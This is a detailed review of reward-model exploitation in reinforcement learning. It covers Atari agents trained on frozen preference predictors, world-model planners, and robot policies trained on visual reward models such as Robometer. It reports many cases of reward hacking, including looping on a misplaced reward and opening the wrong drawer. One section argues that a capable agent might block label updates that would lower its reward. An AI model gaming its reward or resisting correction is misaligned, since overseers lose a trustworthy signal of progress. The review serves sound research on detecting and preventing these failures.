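These results use an objective that requires success at every time step. A second version requires success at least once, which makes a single false positive more valuable, because one state that the classifier wrongly gives a 0.99 probability of success nearly satisfies the objective. With the fixed classifier, the ant did worse under this version, ending 3.93 metres from the goal on average, farther away than it started. The runs varied too much to establish that false positives were the reason.

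### What a few questions add

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, starting from 80 images of success per task. They compared four methods: (1) a fixed classifier, (2) VICE, (3) a classifier updated only with a person's answers to questions, and (4) VICE combined with those questions. The person answered 25 questions for the pushing task, 50 for draping and 75 for the bookshelf, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table shows the success rate over ten trials.

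| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's states as failures | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The answers to the questions affect the classifier differently in the two methods that use them. When they are the only source of new labels, a "no" exposes a false positive and the classifier learns from it. In the combined method, every visited state already counts as a failure, so only a "yes" adds information, by putting a new image among the success examples. This protects real successes from the constant supply of negatives and makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by memorizing the original 80 images.

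Active learning systems commonly ask about the examples on which the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so their robot instead asks about the state with the highest predicted success.

They also tried to make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the image, which can change a neural network's output drastically. Their technique, mixup, trains on blends of two images,

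$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

so that a blend of 70% success and 30% failure has a label of 0.7. In simulation, this helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced performance on pushing. Its purpose was to give the policy a smoother reward, and the team did not test whether it also made the classifier harder to fool.

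The fixed classifier failed on all three real tasks, which is good evidence that its reward was inadequate but weaker evidence that the policy exploited it, since again there are no figures for the predicted reward of the failed behaviour. The table also doesn't show whether negatives or questions work better, because each did better on one task and they tied on the third.

### Planning against a learned model

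A planner compares action sequences before it acts, often using a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This gives the search more ways to fail, because it can try thousands of sequences without moving the robot, and the world model can predict states that those actions would never produce. If the networks are differentiable, the planner can also follow the gradient of the score back to the actions, much like a pixel attack.

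*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated maze. The planner used gradient descent to minimize the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. As gradient descent continued, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around those, showed almost no gap between the two distances.

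Training the world model on states and actions altered to maximize its prediction error improved gradient planning, which then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Retraining the model on the true outcomes of the planner's own action sequences, which resembles adding a policy's states as negatives, did not improve gradient planning. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) instead blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs, leaving only the gradient through the actions.

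However, sampling is not always safe. Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on a task in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall, and executed the current plan after each round of search. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the simulated maze that Agrawal and colleagues used, the final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, so the two papers' results do not conflict.

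The problem on the wall task came from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model's validation loss looked normal, yet the planner exploited the error with oversized actions. Correcting the positions raised final success from 39% to 82%. Without correcting them, Tian and colleagues reached 76% by training a small network to infer actions from the predicted states and penalizing plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. The predicted distance separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

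These errors lie in the world model, because the distance to the goal comes from a fixed formula. Tian and colleagues expect planners to exploit learned reward models in the same way, but did not test this. When a policy trains inside a world model and a learned predictor supplies the reward, errors in either network can produce a false success. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model predicting success for a grasp that fails on the real robot. Its method starts some attempts inside the world model close to the critical moment, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up, and retrains the world model once the policy has changed.

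Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, warn that a policy may find imagined videos that look plausible and fool the vision-language model judging them. Whenever the model classifies a video as a success, their system generates the video again from the same actions with new random noise, and discards the attempt if the model classifies the second video as a failure. A false success that appears under 20% of noise samples passes this check 20% of the time, but one that appears under 90% usually passes. The check therefore mainly removes unstable errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are the easiest for a policy to exploit.

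### Why planning may make correction harder

A continually updated predictor corrects an exploit only after someone has seen and labeled the behaviour. A model-free policy usually drifts into an exploit over many attempts, which gives annotators time to notice. A planning agent may find the exploit in its world model and carry it out in full the first time. In a 2022 argument, this is the central danger even under generous assumptions: the labels are perfect but expensive, the predictor keeps receiving them, and the agent pursues predicted reward. If the first use of an exploit does irreversible damage, the label comes too late. An agent that understood its own training might also foresee that new labels would reduce its reward and try to prevent them.

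A predictor good enough to train a capable agent may also be hard to fool, or the states it rates highest may at least be close to good ones. Designers can also penalize unfamiliar outcomes, use the lowest of several predictions, or keep the agent close to known behavior. But the policy is optimized against these safeguards too, so it may find their errors as well. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, the policy apparently found errors in the network meant to penalize it for leaving the labeled states.

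In the comments on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, one reader argues that developers will need some way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. The essay's author replies that the problem is having an agent optimize a grader's output, rather than planning itself, because the grader must then withstand adversarial inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers exploitation of a helper model more likely when the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward predictor always does. It adds that the risk also depends on the main system's ability.

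The results of Tian and colleagues support one step of the argument, that a planner can discard a working plan for a failing one without trying either. The rest of the argument remains hypothetical. The failures in their experiments did no lasting harm, and the standard planner solved 88% of the wall problems when the agent could observe the result and plan again, with shorter searches. The disagreement is largely about whether designers would have the same chance to correct a more capable system.

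### Few direct tests of reward predictors

Few studies have directly measured how well reward predictors for control resist adversarial inputs. Much of the attack research in robotics targets the policy instead. For example, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual patch that makes a robot fail at its task. The attacker is an outsider who wants the robot to fail, so the results provide little evidence about what a policy could do to its own reward.

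The closest recent test of robot reward models changes the instruction and keeps the images the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 real robot trajectories and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, such as "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl". They counted how often a model scored the same trajectory as a failure under one wording and a success under another. This happened on 5% to 61% of trajectories for general vision-language models, depending on the model and the kind of rewording, and on 3% to 11% for two models trained specifically to score robot behaviour. Larger general models were not reliably more consistent.

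A policy normally cannot reword its instruction, so these rates do not measure how easily it could exploit the model. They do show that some scores are wrong for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour. If training uses a single wording that leads the model to score a certain failure as a success, the error recurs on every attempt, and a policy can learn to repeat that failure. When Jeung and colleagues used the models to pick the best of several recorded trajectories, models with more frequent contradictions in their outputs picked worse trajectories than others with similar average error.

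Text reward models have had more testing of this kind, and even crude inputs can fool them, as when the judge accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer. For control, a direct test would run a pixel attack and a policy search against the same frozen predictor and compare the false rewards they reach. Until then, it is unclear how much protection against pixel attacks would help, because policies make large changes to the scene rather than small changes to the image.

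## Rewards wrong in timing or size: the Atari experiments

A predictor can detect a rewarding event but assign the reward to the wrong moment or give it the wrong size. Both errors can come from labeling whole clips. The best evidence of these errors comes from Atari games, where the score serves as the true reward.

### When the reward arrives

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, annotators compared Atari clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip, so moving a reward from one step to another within a clip does not change the loss on that comparison. Regression on a clip's total score has the same weakness.

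Other clips may show which step earned the reward, because they begin and end at different steps. Suppose an agent always takes a key five steps after reaching the top of a ladder, and the predictor puts the key's reward at the ladder instead. Thirty 25-step clips contain at least one of the two moments. Twenty contain both, and the predictor gives them the right total. The other ten end before the agent takes the key or begin after it has left the top of the ladder, and only they can reveal the error. If the reward is off by a single step, only two of 26 clips can. When labels are scarce, the labeled set may contain very few such clips.

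Shorter clips would identify the timing of rewards more precisely, but they use annotators' time inefficiently. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames instead of clips on simulated robots and found that matching their earlier results would have taken significantly more comparisons. People also needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips.

A reward that arrives early can be useful. With 1,400 comparisons, the simulated robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the predictor also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. This becomes a problem when an agent can repeat that behaviour without going on to succeed.

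Suppose the key is worth 1, and the predictor gives 0.5 for the top of the ladder and 0.5 for the key. Any clip that contains both still adds up to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, which both Atari studies used, an agent that climbs the ladder and takes the key has a predicted return of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.98. An agent that steps down and climbs back up every ten steps instead earns

$$0.5\,(1+\gamma^{10}+\gamma^{20}+\dots)=\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 5.2,$$

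although its true return is zero. If taking the key ends the chance to climb again, looping pays better whenever the predictor puts more than about 9% of the reward on the ladder.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, rewards progress without changing which policies are best (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). It gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. An agent gains potential by climbing the ladder and loses it by stepping down, so looping earns nothing extra. But a predictor is unlikely to learn to deduct reward for stepping down unless the labeled clips show agents leaving the ladder without the key.

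Mistimed rewards do little harm in some games. In Pong, a predictor might give the reward for a point a few steps early, when the ball has passed the opponent's paddle. The agent still has to score to get the reward.

### How large the reward is

Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a safe move always earns 10, while a risky one earns 100 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky move is worth 20 on average. A predictor that predicts 11 for the reward of 100 ranks all the outcomes correctly but gives the risky move an average value of only 2.2, so a policy trained on it chooses the safe move.

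An annotator's mistakes can reveal how much two clips differ in reward, because people tend to make more mistakes when the difference is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better clip 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with exactly this pattern of errors reveal the sizes of rewards, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that in some environments even unlimited error-free comparisons don't provide enough information to find the best policies. The simulated annotator in most of the Atari experiments never made mistakes.

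Clips containing several events provide some information about reward size. A clip with two 10-point events beats one with a single 11-point event but loses to one with a single 100-point event. Such pairs occur by chance, so learning size from them takes more labels.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface. This had two causes, which the experiment does not separate. Comparisons did not capture how many more points the game gives for bringing up a full load of divers than for shooting enemies. The researchers had also hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up by staying down and shooting. The agents scored about 500 on average, against 12,400 for the same algorithm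 trained on the true reward.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the predicted reward, which can also matter. If an agent can delay the end of an episode, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step encourages it to do so. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) tested a hand-written Breakout policy that never releases the ball, and the game ran for 99,994 idle steps before the emulator timed out. The policy had a high average predicted return. Even a predicted reward of 0.01 per idle step would add up to about 1,000 over that many steps. Christiano, Ibarz and their colleagues reduced this risk by hiding episode ends from the agent and shifting the predicted rewards to average zero.

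Scale also causes more ordinary problems. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes an independent attempt to repeat the work of Christiano and colleagues, which included a couple of months of failed training runs. The runs failed because of a mistake in normalizing rewards and pixel values, although the predictor's accuracy had looked fine throughout. Without checking predicted return, a researcher could easily mistake such a failure for exploitation.

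### Labels from the start only

When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training in their Atari experiments, the results were poor, even though the predictor learned from at least 5,000 simulated comparisons. The Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept rallies going by repeating the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the states a policy visits change during training, so early labels capture only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong policy misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few scored ones. A predictor that learned −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else would rate an endless volley as highly as winning the point. Such a predictor omits a real reward rather than adding a false one, so the policy gets no extra reward for scoring. The paper does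 not report how often the volleys appeared.

### Nine games with frozen predictors

The retraining test by Ibarz and colleagues is more direct evidence. For each of their nine games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest), they took the predictor from the most successful run with the full set of labels and used it to train a new agent for 50 million steps.

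The new agent learned from a finished predictor rather than one that kept changing, but it did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the published training curves, which cover one run of each of these three games, the return according to the predictor rose dramatically while the game score plummeted, so the agent was exploiting the predictor rather than failing to learn.

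A version of the same method that used live labels and some automatically generated ones had reached average scores of about 35,000 in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. Retraining on a frozen predictor also gave poor results in HalfCheetah.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to coarse timing in the predicted rewards. They compared predicted and true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and the two generally agreed better over the longer stretches. Small timing errors would have this effect. If a reward is predicted five steps early, a third of the 25-step stretches that contain either moment have the wrong total, but only 1% of the 1,000-step stretches do. An agent that plays normally still collects roughly the right total, but it can collect the wrong total by looping around the early reward.

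Two of the three games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, also have sparse rewards. Most clips contain no points, so many comparisons are ties and few show where the reward belongs. The predictors still fit their labels about as well as possible in both games. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its lower limit because the predictor ignored tiny differences in score, but the agent still played well.

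No later work seems to have repeated the full nine-game test. The closest is *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which trained predictors by regression on the true reward and then trained new policies on them for 10 million steps. In Breakout, the policy scored 141.9, compared with 360.3 for one trained on the true reward. The predictor had learned to follow the ball rather than the displayed score, which changes one step after the reward arrives. Since its rewards came at the right times, mistiming is unlikely to explain the lower score. However, the comparison gives only true scores, so it does not show whether the policy exploited the predictor.

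### Stuck on the ladder

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of the agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped toward the suspect and missed, which suggests that the predictor also rewarded near misses.

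The player needs keys to open doors and reach new rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires at least three of its four keys and visits to at least 15 of its 24 rooms. An agent can take each key only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues built a three-state model of this situation. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0 and, with a small probability ε at each step, leaves it for an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of *M* and sends it back to the start. If *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages a reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose a predictor gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, instead of −1. Staying there then has a predicted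 reward of 5 per step, while going for the goal averages only about 1.03, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting to leave the common state. The policy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues attribute such errors to people's expectations. A person comparing an agent near the key with one far from it may prefer the first because it is about to succeed. Under the standard formula, that preference counts as evidence of reward already earned. This explanation is plausible for human labels, but it cannot fully explain the errors of the frozen predictors. Ibarz and colleagues took those predictors from the best of several runs, and they had several runs only with the simulated annotator. That annotator counts only the points scored within each clip. Coarse timing can cause a predictor to assign reward to the ladder even without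 such expectations.

The automatic labels may have contributed in the runs that used them. These runs added 1,000 comparisons in which a clip of expert play was always labeled better than a clip of the agent from before its main training, regardless of the points scored in either. A predictor trained on these labels could reward an agent simply for being where an expert would be.

### How live labels close a loophole

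If the predictor is still receiving labels, an agent that loops around a misplaced reward produces the clips needed to correct that reward. Suppose a clip shows the agent reaching the top of the ladder twice without taking the key, for a predicted total of 1, and the annotator compares it with a clip in which nothing happens. The predictor gives the looping clip a 73% chance of being preferred, but the correct label is a tie, so the next update lowers the reward for the ladder. Clips in which the agent takes the key are still preferred, so training has to move the lost reward toward the key.

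The learning algorithm in the study by Ibarz and colleagues stores past steps without their rewards and uses the current predictor to compute the reward whenever it reuses a step. Correcting the predictor therefore also removes the reward from earlier loops. Christiano and colleagues gave recent behaviour extra weight by training the predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) found that a reward predictor for Seaquest overrated a policy that did nothing. Adding one recording of an idle agent to the ranked examples corrected this error.

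The correction takes time, though. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, and by the end of training their schedule provided only about five comparisons per 100,000 steps. If an exploit takes up 10% of the agent's time, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten clips in those comparisons shows it. At 1%, the chance is about 10%. Human annotators also labeled clips only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so the agent had plenty of time to practise an exploit.

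Ibarz and colleagues conclude that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen", but they also saw the score drop temporarily with live labels while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. A team that stopped training during one of these drops would end up with an agent that was exploiting its predictor. In a game, the team could see the problem from the score, but on a task without a score, the rising predicted reward would look like progress.

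Live labels also did not guarantee good results. In Private Eye, agents trained on live preferences did worse than agents that only imitated the expert, unless the researchers added the automatic labels. The Seaquest agents never learned to surface in any version of the experiment. Neither result proves exploitation, but both show that the absence of persistent reward hacking does not mean the learned reward is correct.

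Live updates also depend on the quality of the new labels. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) considers predictors that learn from an automatic reward signal the agent can exploit. A live predictor would learn to reward the exploit, so the researchers froze theirs after an initial period of data collection. This worked where the early data captured the true reward. In an environment called Absent Supervisor, the early data did not capture it, and the agent exploited the frozen predictor.

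When labels are reliable, it is still common to label the agent's new behaviour periodically. Kharyal and colleagues do this in their 2026 experiments with both ratings and preferences. They note that, for the same number of labels, an annotator who compares trajectories has to assess twice as many as one who rates them.

### When the annotator wanted something else

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents with human annotators, who kept labeling throughout training. Agents trained on human labels scored about the same as those trained on the simulated annotator's labels in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each condition had only one human-labeled run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

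In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score does not penalize death. The resulting agent was passive, which made it less likely to die. The predictor had learned something the annotator did prefer, so the agent's low score does not show that it exploited the predictor. Random labeling mistakes also contributed to the low score. The researchers estimated that people mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons. In tests with the simulated annotator, this much noise did little damage in most games but considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

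The annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The result resembles the frozen agent on its ladder, but here the misplaced reward came from the labels. Marklund and colleagues' explanation fits this case much better than it fits the frozen predictors.

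The annotators preferred hitting the ball to scoring in Breakout as well as Pong, and as a result the agents sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. This case is harder to classify, because the annotators probably did not want the agent to drop the ball on purpose. Christiano and colleagues had told them that letting the ball fall was bad play in Breakout. But they had also told them to judge only what they could see, and a clip that starts just after the restart shows the easy hit without the drop that made it possible.

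## Failures that look like progress: robots trained on visual rewards

In the Atari experiments, the game score fell when an agent exploited its predictor, so the problem was visible in the score. A robot's policy can go wrong less visibly. If the reward model scores one kind of failure as progress, the policy can fail that way more often even as it completes its task more often than before.

The clearest cases involve general visual reward models, which score video of a robot against a written instruction and need no new labels for each task. They are attractive because human verdicts are slow and expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and found that as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent, a high score consistently becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the task.

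### Scoring video against an instruction

Robometer, the reward model by Liang and colleagues, takes an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame, it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given a second video, it also estimates which of the two carries out the instruction better. The team started from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The training data include real failures and artificial ones made from successful recordings. To make the artificial failures, the team reversed stretches of video and labeled them with falling progress, and paired videos with instructions for other tasks and labeled them with a progress of 0.

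Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) adapted the same family of models in *RoboReward* to give each attempt one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Most of their videos also showed successes, so they used language models to write new instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, they relabeled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. The resulting training set had 45,072 scored examples. The smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.85 points on the test set, compared with 1.45 when trained without the generated failures. The larger model, RoboReward-8B, averaged 0.67, the lowest error of the 22 models they tested.

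RoboReward-8B was accurate enough to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate, measured over 20 trials, rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the same training reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that had also trained on robotics data, it reached only 10% and 45%.

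Liang and colleagues later found serious false positives in the smaller version of RoboReward. They trained a robot to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table, and ended each attempt as soon as the reward model detected success. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot moved some other object. Of the successes it reported during training, 6 were real and 45 were false, while all 18 that Robometer reported were real. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. The two models were probably scoring different behaviour, because each policy trained on its own model's scores, and a policy rewarded for moving the wrong object will do it more often.

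On a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, which caused the robot to start the lid step. After training, the policy dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack and still succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 70% for a policy trained on Robometer.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may also miss rare or subtle failures. It cannot measure contact forces or grip firmness, so it can detect a failure that depends on these only once the effects appear in the video.

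### The wrong drawer

Robometer had a clean record on the bowl task but not on a task with several similar objects. In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. The researchers count an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and does not complete the task.

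The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, and the reward was the success probability that Robometer, a frozen reward model, gave at the last frame. The researchers tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions. Robometer received only camera images, while the researchers determined the real outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions.

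Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. The table gives average changes in percentage points, over five runs each for Robometer and the completion signal and three each for the others.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
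| Robometer with its developers' own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both increased in all five Robometer runs. Training on the completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is actually open, increased success at least as much, and its small rise in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. Since the task, starting policy and learning algorithm were identical, the difference must come from the reward. Three more runs of each kind gave a similar result, and over all eight runs of each kind the difference in wrong-drawer failures was 8.3 points (p = 0.0002). Thresholds from 5 to 40 mm gave the same pattern as the original 20 mm threshold.

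Task success rose from about 17% to 27%, but the trained policy failed by opening the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts. A team that tracked only task success would have missed this and probably been satisfied with the improvement.

The developers' recipe rewards the policy for predicted progress and ends the attempt once Robometer's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, the prediction passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. The bowl task contained different kinds of objects, whereas the right and wrong drawers differ only in their position in the cabinet. Vision-language models are known to struggle with such spatial distinctions, which may explain why Robometer did so well on the bowl task and so badly on the drawer task.

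The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, with a real cabinet matched to the simulated one and 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before reward training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

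No policy trained on the real robot, so these trials show that the learned behaviour transfers, but not what training on real video would produce. Robometer does make a similar error on real video, though. In the initial policy's trials, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

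A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On the initial policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

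where λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The initial policy failed 424 times. In 352 of those attempts it did neither thing, and often made little progress at all, and Robometer separated these from successes well, with an AUROC of 0.914. Only 72 were wrong-drawer failures, so λ is 0.17, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives 0.850. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

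Something similar happened with a second starting policy, which had already trained on both reward models. Over 20,992 attempts by this policy and its trained versions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 between successes and wrong-drawer failures, so it usually scored wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. Of the 16 attempts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

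To find the cause, the researchers rescored 3,584 attempts with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", every average fell below 0.02, so the score depends strongly on the kind of task. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", the average rose slightly to 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and fell slightly to 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. The ranking stayed the same even though the top drawer was now the correct one. By contrast, Jeung and colleagues found reward models whose outputs changed when an instruction was reworded without a change of meaning.

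RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one. Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a model can reject many such pairs by recognizing that the robot is doing an entirely different task. *CriticHack* recommends training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

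### Why success rose anyway

The reweighting formula implies that weak optimization makes an outcome more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes could therefore become more common by replacing attempts that achieved little, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

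Comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training confirms that training mostly turned plain failures into purposeful attempts, some of them aimed at the wrong drawer. Over five Robometer runs from the second starting policy, 302 attempts changed from plain failure to success and 189 from plain failure to the wrong drawer. Only 45 changed from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 changed from the wrong drawer to success.

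Stronger optimization can make this hidden failure obvious. In another version of the experiment, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a small selector that chose its starting noise from 24 fixed patterns. With so few options, training could concentrate on the ones with the highest scores. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on task completion reached 54 successes, so the fixed patterns could produce the right behaviour.

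Across two tasks, two reward models and two learning algorithms, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 such runs. The formula predicted the sizes of the changes fairly well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

### Predictions made before training

An explanation fitted to finished experiments can be wrong, so the researchers also made predictions for a new task before training began. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position and only slightly by its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target in this task, and the formula has to compare the two outcomes directly.

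Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. The researchers therefore expected trouble when the decoy was in the second position and was nearly the same red as the target. They expected none when the two cubes swapped places. They also expected none when the decoy stayed in the second position but was blue in half the training attempts. Robometer scored blue stacks very low, and the policy would choose between the positions in much the same way whatever the decoy's colour, so choosing the first position would earn a higher score on average.

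| Target | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second position | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First position | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two safe arrangements, training on Robometer also raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model was either very harmful or almost as good as the true reward, depending on the cubes' positions.

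The result depends on which outcomes are compared. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the rule used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. The correct comparison was with target stacks, which scored 0.73, but to choose it the researchers had to know that the policy picked cubes by position. Applying the formula separately to each decoy colour would also have given a wrong prediction for the third arrangement.

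*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check that a team can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once from the starting conditions used for evaluation.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they can replace.

In all nine studies where the researchers applied it, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase. They increased in five studies and did not in the other four. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the studies share two tasks and a few starting policies, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated tests would.

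In these studies the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A simulator can sort the attempts automatically, and a person could sort a real robot's attempts by watching the videos. But someone has to decide in advance which kind of failure to look for. The check also measures only behaviour that the initial policy shows, so it could miss a trick that the policy learns during training.

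### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward model, weaker optimization only slows the problem, since wrong-drawer failures increased as the policy moved further from its starting point at every checkpoint the researchers measured. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" did not help either, because the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

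A classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels did work, raising success from the second starting policy by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. However, it needed hundreds of labeled attempts at that task, and a general reward model should save that work.

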